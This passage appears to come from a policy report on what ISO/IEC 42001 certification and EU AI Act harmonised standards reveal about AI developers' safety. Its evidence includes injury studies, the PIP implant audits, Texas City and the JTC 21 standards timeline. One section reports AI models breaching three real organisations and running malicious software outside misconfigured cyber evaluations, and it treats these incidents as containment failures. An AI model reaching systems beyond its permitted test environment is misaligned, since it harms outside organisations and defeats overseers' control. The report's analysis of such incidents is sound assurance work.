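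The Alberta study used a similar method and found a similar headline result, but its two injury measures differ widely. Lost-time injuries fell by 14% more at certified firms, while disabling injuries fell by only 3% more, with a confidence interval that just touches zero effect. Alberta's "disabling" category is broader because it also counts workers who went back to modified duties without losing time. Some of the fall in lost-time injuries may therefore have come from employers giving light work to people who would otherwise have stayed at home. This explanation fits the OHSAS 18001 result less well, because restricted-work cases fell there too.

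Effects also vary a lot between programmes that carry the same name. ConstructConnect, a construction trade outlet, reports that the Canadian certificate reduced lost-time injuries by an estimated 28% in Ontario, 19% in Saskatchewan, and 9% in British Columbia and Alberta. The researchers thought that Ontario's larger firms might explain part of the difference. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) also reports that, among certified companies, injury rates differed between those with high and low audit scores. A certificate shows only that a company passed its audit, so it is worth asking for the auditor's full report.

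*The consequences of ISO 45001*, a Korean study, compared matched workplaces with and without a certificate. At the certified ones, managers were more involved in safety, workers took part more, and safety was better integrated into the business, but the number of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. The certificate may still have had a modest effect, which a small sample can easily miss. Even so, real improvements in how a certified site manages safety are not enough to infer that fewer people get hurt there.

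*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) gives the more encouraging result for complicated technologies. In a sample of 211 listed American manufacturers, safety improved after certification, and improved more in complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. A frontier developer's systems probably fit that description, though the improvement was still in ordinary workplace safety.

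### Pollution, quality and information security

The estimate for ISO 14001 depends much more on modelling. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of air-pollution rules. The average was 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a difference of about four days a year. Their model estimated that joining reduced a facility's share by 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 7%, or 25 days a year. If both figures are right, the certified facilities would have averaged roughly 6.6 points more than the others had they not joined.

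This conclusion comes from a two-step model. The first step predicts which facilities join, using factors such as their compliance history, size, inspections and neighbourhood. The second estimates compliance while correcting for unobserved traits that might influence both joining and compliance. To separate the two steps, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions in 1995 and 1996 affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. They argue that the rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not amounts of pollution. One could object that a bigger polluter usually has more equipment that can fall out of compliance. They report that the result holds without this assumption and in several simpler models, so the direction of the effect looks reasonably solid, though the 25-day figure looks less so. There is also an unexplained error in the raw averages.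 The paper gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample too, which can't be right if 96% of the facilities averaged 12.5%.

In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, the same researchers looked beyond compliance and found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did. But Nemati and colleagues list several studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. The chemical industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, also required members to run a management system, yet Potoski and Prakash cite research that found no improvement in members' emissions. They suspect that ISO 14001's outside audits explain the difference, because audits discourage members from joining for the reputation and then doing nothing. That would favour a third-party certificate over a developer's own statement that it follows a standard.

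ISO 9001 is about consistent quality, so a large effect on safety would be surprising, and Levine and Toffel didn't find one. Adopters were more likely to survive than matched companies, and the surviving adopters grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not change. The injuries that disappeared may have been inexpensive ones, rather than the severe ones that would matter most to an assessor of catastrophic risk.

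Bennear's study largely avoids self-selection by firms, because the 14 states required plants to plan. But states chose whether to pass such a law, and those that did may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways. With that reservation, plants under the rules cut their releases more and were more likely to reduce toxic chemicals at the source. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, because using fewer chemicals can save money, which gives a plant a reason to carry out its plan.

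Information security would be the closest comparison to AI, but the evidence there is poor. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* covers 111 companies' announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and finds that share prices rose, evidently because investors approved. However, share prices are a weak proxy for break-ins, and a sound study of certificates and breaches would have to account for better monitoring, which leads companies to discover more breaches.

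### The PIP breast implants

An individual certificate can mean very little even if the average effect is 20%. The best-documented example is that of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. EU law required manufacturers of such devices to have their quality systems approved by a notified body, an authorised outside assessor of their choice. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

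The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* sets out the facts. TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, including an inspection at the factory, and then check periodically that PIP was following it. If the system implemented the relevant harmonised standards (European standards written to support the law), TÜV Rheinland had to presume that it met the legal requirements. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine PIP's dossier on the implant's design, manufacture and performance.

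Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

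Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that the assessor's work did not serve to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nothing suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive on medical devices required. The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release on the ruling, adds that the assessor's involvement serves to protect patients, but that national law decides whether a negligent assessor must compensate them. The EU court did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland had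 been negligent.

A duty that begins only when an assessor has evidence is somewhat circular, because an assessor who reads no invoices and tests no implants will seldom find any. The EU changed the rules in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices.

PIP's fraud is no reason to suspect AI developers of the same, but even an honest developer can end up selling a product that differs from the one in its files. Engineers may loosen a filter after customers complain, or switch it off for one group of users, while the auditor's test report still describes the old version. An auditor who samples the paperwork would find it complete. Auditors could check the product itself, as they could by cutting open an implant, if they sent test requests to the live service without telling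 the team that runs it.

### Texas City

The studies of certified workplaces all count ordinary injuries, and a good record on those is surprisingly weak evidence about the risk of disasters. Better statistics would not remove this limitation.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007), usually called the Baker Panel report, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had been tracking injury rates, and the panel concluded that BP had mistaken their improvement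 for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

The two kinds of accident have different causes. Handrails and gloves prevent common injuries, but they do nothing about a failed level gauge on a tower full of hydrocarbons. Common injuries are so much more numerous that they dominate the statistics, so a site could halve its injury rate while its pressure equipment decayed. The panel also criticised BP's process-safety audits for concentrating on whether the required management systems were in place. It saw little sign that BP had used the audits to check whether those systems were producing safe operation.

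Major accidents are too rare for a study to reliably detect a modest effect of certification. Suppose that certification cuts major accidents by 20%, and that a researcher follows two equally large groups of comparable sites, one certified and one not. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need roughly 350 major accidents in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified group. (If *N* is the expected number in the uncertified group, the expected difference, 0.2*N*, has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, √(1.8*N*), which gives *N* ≈ 350.) Injuries in American factories easily reach such numbers, but refinery explosions don't, and one hopes that AI catastrophes never will.

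A developer can make BP's mistake with its own figures. It might report that insults, bad medical advice and copyright complaints have all fallen by half. These are worthwhile improvements, but the figures measure frequent failures in ordinary use, and an assessor can learn almost nothing from them about whether a patient expert could get past the filter against biological weapons.

### What carries over to AI

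Nobody can yet run a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001. Few leading AI companies are known to hold a certificate, their certificates cover different things, and there is no official count of AI accidents like the American injury statistics. The case for expecting some benefit relies on how a management system changes a firm's behaviour. Potoski and Prakash think that it mainly corrects breaches that come from ignorance, because it makes a firm look for the causes of its failures. AI developers can fail in this way too, for instance by forgetting to retest a filter after they update the model behind it.

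Other conditions transfer less well. The facilities in the ISO 14001 study had to obey the Clean Air Act and averaged about two government inspections over 1995 and 1996. Potoski and Prakash explicitly do not claim that certification would work if the compulsory rules were weaker. No inspector checks a frontier developer's filter against a legal limit. Employers also bear part of the cost when a worker is injured, while the victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers to the developer.

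The certificate may also soon lose its value as a signal. Business customers like to see certificates, so a developer has commercial reasons to get one whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Potoski and Prakash point out that a scheme does little to distinguish its members once everybody has joined.

A certified developer has already had serious incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, that the incidents went back to April, and that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident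 in September. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and it was presumably still valid at the time of the incidents.

These incidents show that a certified management system does not guarantee containment during tests, but they are much weaker evidence about whether certification helps. Suppose someone thinks certification is equally likely to cut such incidents by 20% or to have no effect. An incident at a certified developer is 0.8 times as probable if certification has the 20% effect as if it has none, so it should lower their confidence in that effect from 50% to about 44%. If they were instead comparing a 99% reduction with no effect, the same incident would lower their confidence in the reduction from 50% to about 1%, but the workplace studies give no reason to expect a reduction that large.

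There is also no comparison group. Certified developers build some of the most capable models and run risky cyber evaluations on them, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident than a company that sells a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic found and published its incidents, but a developer with poor monitoring might have had similar ones without noticing. Since Anthropic's public description of its certificate gives no detailed scope, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor had reason to look at how the company sets up its evaluations.

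The incidents are still more informative than most figures a developer publishes. Process-safety engineers pay close attention to small leaks because the failures that cause them can also cause an explosion. A model that reaches real organisations from what should have been a closed test is a similar warning, even if the damage is limited. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. If those evaluations are within the certificate's scope, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires Anthropic to find the cause and correct it. An assessor should ask for the record of that work, and for the date on which Anthropic's own monitoring first detected the April breach.

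## Finding out which AI Act standards exist and why they came late

A developer that sells in the European Union may cite a different kind of standard, called a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and leaves much of the technical detail to these standards. A company that follows one can gain a legal benefit that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide. But the first of them gained legal effect only in October 2026, nearly a year and a half after the original deadline. A developer's claim to meet "the European standards" is therefore worth checking against the ones that existed at the time.

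The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* gives AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The request does not cover general-purpose models, whose providers have separate duties under the Act.

### From request to citation

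The European Commission described most of the procedure on 12 February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI standards it works as follows:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It chose CEN and CENELEC, which had set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.
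2. JTC 21's working groups write a draft. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who explain the law but don't vote or write the text.
3. JTC 21 sends the draft to the Commission for comments.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment, and the national members vote.
5. The working group deals with the comments, and the national members normally hold a second, formal vote.
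6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
7. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A company can follow a standard as soon as it is published, but doing so has no special legal effect until the Commission cites the standard. Even after that, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

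The Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC for its final assessment. The requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible. The requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The first standard to be cited was nevertheless about how a company organises itself, because Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system.

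### What citation gives a company

Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements covered by the standard or the part of it that the company follows. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies repeats this rule and its limit. A provider that follows the cited standard on quality management therefore still has to show separately that its system is accurate, robust and secure.

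The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes companies that rely on a cited standard as "automatically deemed compliant". The phrase is slightly too strong, because an authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that demonstrates compliance in its own way has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough, and most companies would rather avoid that. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers less protection than harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

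### The fallback the Commission did not use

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if the Official Journal also cites no standard covering the relevant requirements and the Commission expects no such citation within a reasonable period.

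Common specifications would give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They would be slightly more binding, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

By February 2026 the standards were well past their deadline, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred the standards process because that process reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

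The Commission's preference is understandable. Writing the rules itself would have required finding the technical expertise, and companies might then have had to switch methods when the standards arrived. But the Commission had a legal tool meant for this kind of delay and decided not to use it.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) dates the first request to May 2023. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives the dates when the first standard, EN 18286, was adopted and cited.

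| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request, C(2023) 3215 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds several problems |
| 30 April 2025 | The first request's deadline passes without a finished standard |
| 2025 | A new request, C(2025) 3871, replaces the first |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
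| End of January 2026 | The public enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 closes without enough support |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cites EN 18286 |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the measures of October 2025. The two bodies' technical boards wanted the main AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with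 any comments in the next version of the standard.

prEN 18286, the draft of EN 18286, failed its enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21. A draft needs the support of enough national members, and those members must also represent enough of the population, so that neither a few large countries nor many small ones can push a standard through alone. The draft met neither requirement. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor prepared responses, and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to consider requests to change them.

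The failed vote probably improved the standard, because JTC 21 had to work through the comments before publication. If enough members had voted in favour, the shortcut would have let CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and leave the comments for the next version. The revised draft presumably went to a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it about five and a half months after the enquiry closed, and the Commission cited it three months later.

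*Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that EN 18286 was the first standard cited for the AI Act and that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Any developer that claimed such a presumption from an AI Act standard before 14 October 2026 was therefore mistaken.

### The other JTC 21 standards

The table gives the stage each of the other projects had reached in February 2026, according to ETUC. Several drafts were then close to a public enquiry and have probably advanced since. Before relying on a draft, an assessor should check its current stage with their national standards body, where the newsletter refers readers for details.

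| Document | Subject | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission before enquiry; revised scope awaiting approval |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to the Commission before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission before enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under revision; due at the Commission by 15 June |
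| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Under revision; due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | In enquiry until 10 February |
| prEN ISO/IEC TR 23281 | Tasks in natural language processing | Approved with comments |
| prEN ISO/IEC TR 23282 | Evaluation of natural language processing | Approved with comments |
| prEN 18274 | Competence of AI ethicists | Approved with comments, which the group was still discussing |
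| prEN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | In enquiry until 12 February; CEN adopted it in March |
| Technical report | How the AI Act standards fit together | Reviewed by the Commission, not yet in enquiry |
| Cybersecurity and conformity assessment | – | No stage reported |

Some of these documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, were never candidates for citation. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to hold a certificate for a European AI standard and still have no presumption of conformity.

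### Who blames what for the delay

The Commission mostly attributes the delay to JTC 21. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the "challenges being faced within JTC 21". Its February 2025 review, which involved about a dozen officials, had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. These were basic problems, and a deadline was less than three months away. Some took a long time to settle. The scope of the risk management draft was still awaiting approval a year later.

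CEN and CENELEC put more weight on the number of people involved. They say that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants yet in European AI standardisation, and that they have to balance speed against inclusiveness and consensus. The survey described in ETUC's newsletter counted 195 eligible participants. A group that size takes a while to agree on the wording of a requirement, and this one also has to satisfy the national members in the enquiry. Slow drafting can't be the whole explanation, though, because prEN 18286 failed to get enough votes even after the boards stepped in.

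JTC 21 also needed a new standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires, although an international standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and rejected it because it found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, not by reference to the organisation's own objectives.

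The standards were late partly because of the timetable. The Commission made its first request before the EU had adopted the AI Act, so the experts spent more than a year drafting requirements for a law whose text could still change. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, they had nine months left before the deadline. The Commission replaced the request in 2025. Starting early was sensible in principle, but the deadline was optimistic for about ten related subjects, most of them new to standardisation.

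Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the delay. The Commission has an interest in stressing the committee's difficulties, and CEN and CENELEC have an interest in presenting it as a necessary consequence of broad participation.

### Speed, industry weight and secrecy

The small drafting group of October 2025 drew on existing experts, so it was quicker than a full working group but less open. CEN and CENELEC defended it as "exceptional and temporary", and pointed out that the working groups would still see the drafts and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. They also said they had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. But it is usually much easier to influence a draft during drafting than to change it afterwards. If the formal vote is skipped, a critic's comment may not affect the standard until the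 second edition.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society group, filed the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

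The Commission replied that industry participation is reasonable because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited JTC 21's spring 2025 survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

The survey can't settle the matter, because only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC's newsletter warns that the sample may not be representative. More than half of 146 means at least 74 people. If all 49 who didn't answer came from industry, which is an extreme assumption, those 74 would be only 38% of the committee. Counting experts also doesn't show who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting, or whether any of the "independents" are consultants with corporate clients.

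Outside interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays the four representative organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI. The Commission concedes that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

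The dispute about secrecy is about when a standard becomes law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts both rulings but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that view, the public has a strong claim to see EN 18286 now, but not its drafts or the minutes of the meetings that produced it. The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

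Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. The platform that stores JTC 21's documents records only which national standards body appointed each expert.

When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for agendas, minutes and affiliations, the Commission answered that the responsible department didn't receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet at least five of its officials have access to JTC 21's folders, and several attend the meetings. The answer may be legally correct, because access to someone else's platform may not count as holding the documents, but it leaves the public with nowhere to request them.

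The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announced the inquiry in September 2025. It lasted more than a year. In her opening letter, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), sent the Commission questions and asked to inspect its documents. By April 2026 she was satisfied on several points, including how the Commission monitors JTC 21. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness.

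In her conclusion of 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to comply, but her request makes it harder for the Commission to treat secrecy as a private matter for CEN and CENELEC.

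The law on standardisation may also change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one that governs the whole procedure. The proposal still needs approval from the Parliament and the member states.

Secrecy also makes these standards harder to use as a benchmark. If a European standard leaves out a numerical limit, an outsider can't tell from the published text whether the experts found no defensible figure, ran out of time, or gave way to companies that didn't want one.

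### How the missing standards moved the law

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days before the first of those dates, delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

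Late standards were one of several reasons for postponing the original date. The European Union's regulation also cites the late arrival of common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the regulation, starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much. The mention of common specifications is a little odd, because five months earlier the Commission had said it had no plans to write any. Since national authorities were also late, the date might have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

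The postponement also exempts more systems from the law. Under the amended Act, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new duties as long as its design stays the same. The effect may be smaller for AI than for ordinary machinery, because developers update their systems often and a significant change brings the full duties into force.

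The standards bodies now have more time, but they will also have more work. The regulation requires the Commission to request further documents that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws. These documents are supposed to build on the AI Act standards once the Commission has cited those standards.

EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the enquiry on another standard would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite the standard by 2 December 2027. Even then, companies would have no time to put it into practice before the duties began. Skipping the formal vote could save a few months. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so if a standard is late again, companies will have to show that they comply without it, unless the EU postpones the duties a second time.

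## Reading the European standards for a required level of safety

The AI Act is a product-safety law, and standards for other products often set limits that a product can fail to meet. A harmonised standard is therefore more likely than ISO/IEC 42001 to contain a required level of safety.

So far the European AI standards set no required level of safety. EN 18286, the first one cited, leaves the risks of an AI system to a second standard, prEN 18228, which is still a draft. That draft leaves the choice of an acceptable level of risk to the provider, the AI Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no figure.

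These standards cover high-risk systems, so a frontier developer would apply them to a hiring tool built on its model, for example, not to the model itself. They are still worth reading closely, because writing them raised the same question as judging a frontier safeguard.

### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) is the draft of EN 18286 that went to public enquiry in October 2025. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also includes customer expectations. A quality management system based on the draft can therefore only be as specific as the regulatory requirements.

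Clause 8.1 covers the risks of the AI system in two sentences. The provider must run a risk management system aimed at "a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights", but the draft doesn't define "high". The provider can use prEN 18228, in whole or in part, for the risk management system.

Under Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the AI Act, clause 8.1 gives a presumption of conformity only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9 of the Act. The provider therefore has to show compliance with Article 9 separately, and without a presumption until the Commission cites a standard on risk management.

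Numbers first come up in clause 8.4, on testing. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. A numerical limit is only one option, and the provider chooses its value. Developer A from the earlier example, whose filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, could set its limit at 90% and pass, while Developer B could set its limit at 99.9% and also pass.

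The clause does rule out some bad practice. The tests must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, follow best practice and be reproducible, and the provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market. The limit belongs in the test plan, so a provider that set it after seeing the results would need to explain why.

Later clauses also rely on the provider's own judgement. When a system changes, the provider must check that the risks are still acceptable under its own risk management system. The provider's procedures for monitoring after release define what counts as a breach, including how far a result may exceed a threshold before anyone has to act. The only fixed numbers in the draft are deadlines for reporting serious incidents (two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else), so an inspector could not tell from the text whether a system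 was too dangerous to sell.

JTC 21 revised the draft after the enquiry, so an assessor should check these clauses in the published standard. The standard is now "primarily" for organisations that provide high-risk systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, CEN's catalogue entry for the approved text. The draft's scope did not include this restriction. At least one definition has a new number and new wording, so other clause numbers may have changed too. In its announcement, CEN-CENELEC describes the published standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control, documentation and consistency. It would probably have mentioned a required level of safety if the revision had added one.

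Most providers of high-risk systems can verify their own quality management systems before a product goes on sale, while outside assessors check those used for biometric identification, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on the draft. A provider may therefore set its own target, test against it and confirm that it has passed.

### Criteria without a level in prEN 18228

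CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft of prEN 18228 that went to public enquiry in May 2026. According to its scope, providers must establish objective criteria for the acceptability of risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft still has serious requirements for the criteria. Management needs a policy for setting them. The provider then follows one process to set criteria for each residual risk (a risk that remains after control measures) and another for the overall residual risk. The second process matters because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. A provider that looked at the hazards one at a time could accept all 20 without noticing the combined risk.

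An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, and the draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Developer A would presumably need more than a manager's signature to justify its 90%. Data can show how often the filter fails and perhaps how much harm follows, but how much harm is acceptable is a value judgement. "Objective" can reasonably mean that the provider writes its criteria down in advance, bases them on evidence where evidence exists, and applies them consistently. Developers A and B could both do that and keep their different targets.

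For catastrophic misuse, the draft prEN 18228 is better than ISO/IEC 42001 in at least one respect. It notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional, whereas ISO/IEC 42001's list of risk sources omits deliberate misuse. The draft also has a hierarchy of risk control, the kind of order of preference HSE looks for before it recognises a document as good practice.

The definition of harm has narrowed slightly between drafts. In the 2025 draft of EN 18286, damage to property or the environment counted as harm in its own right. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from May 2026, quotes a newer definition from prEN 18228, which counts damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only if it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights. An attack on a power grid would still qualify, because hospital patients can be harmed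 when the power fails.

The draft standard prEN 18228 carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. "EN 18228" did not exist in the summer of 2026, so no developer could truthfully claim then to meet it.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The accuracy standard might be the most likely of the AI Act standards to contain a number, but work on it has barely begun. In early 2026 prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness, but JTC 21 has since split the series into more parts. Part 1 now covers only logging, and Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's standards catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, which started on 4 August 2026 according to the German standards body DIN's project page, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*.

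StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The earlier plan for Part 2 was similar. According to DIN, it consisted of "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields or applications. If Part 4 keeps that approach, each provider will probably work out its own accuracy target.

A high accuracy figure could also be useless for judging a safeguard. Suppose a filter receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that lets everything through is right about 999,900 of them, so its accuracy is 99.99%. A useful requirement would have to address the 100 dangerous requests, including attempts to disguise them. Such a requirement would be closer to robustness and cybersecurity than to accuracy as most people understand it.

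The 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists prEN 18282 as the future standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and suggests that providers ask their suppliers to follow its security-by-design principles. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC still listed cybersecurity among the areas that the wider set of standards would support. Until the text of prEN 18282 is final, it is unclear whether the standard will set a value, such as the share of attacks that a system must withstand.

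### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not serve

The Commission objected to ISO/IEC 42001 partly over the meaning of risk. The standard belongs to a tradition in which risk is the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act and the European drafts, risk covers only harm, measured by its probability and severity.

If a release would probably earn a developer a great deal of money but slightly raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack, then under the first definition both the uncertain revenue and the possible deaths can enter the risk assessment, as effects on the developer's objectives. Under the second, only the deaths count towards the size of the risk. The revenue may still influence whether the developer thinks the risk is worth taking, but it can't make the risk smaller. In keeping with the second definition, the scope of prEN 18228 excludes risks faced by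 organisations.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to estimate the consequences for individuals and societies. The two standards differ more in which risks an organisation has to look for. An organisation following ISO/IEC 42001 starts from its own objectives, while a provider following prEN 18228 starts from the hazards of the system.

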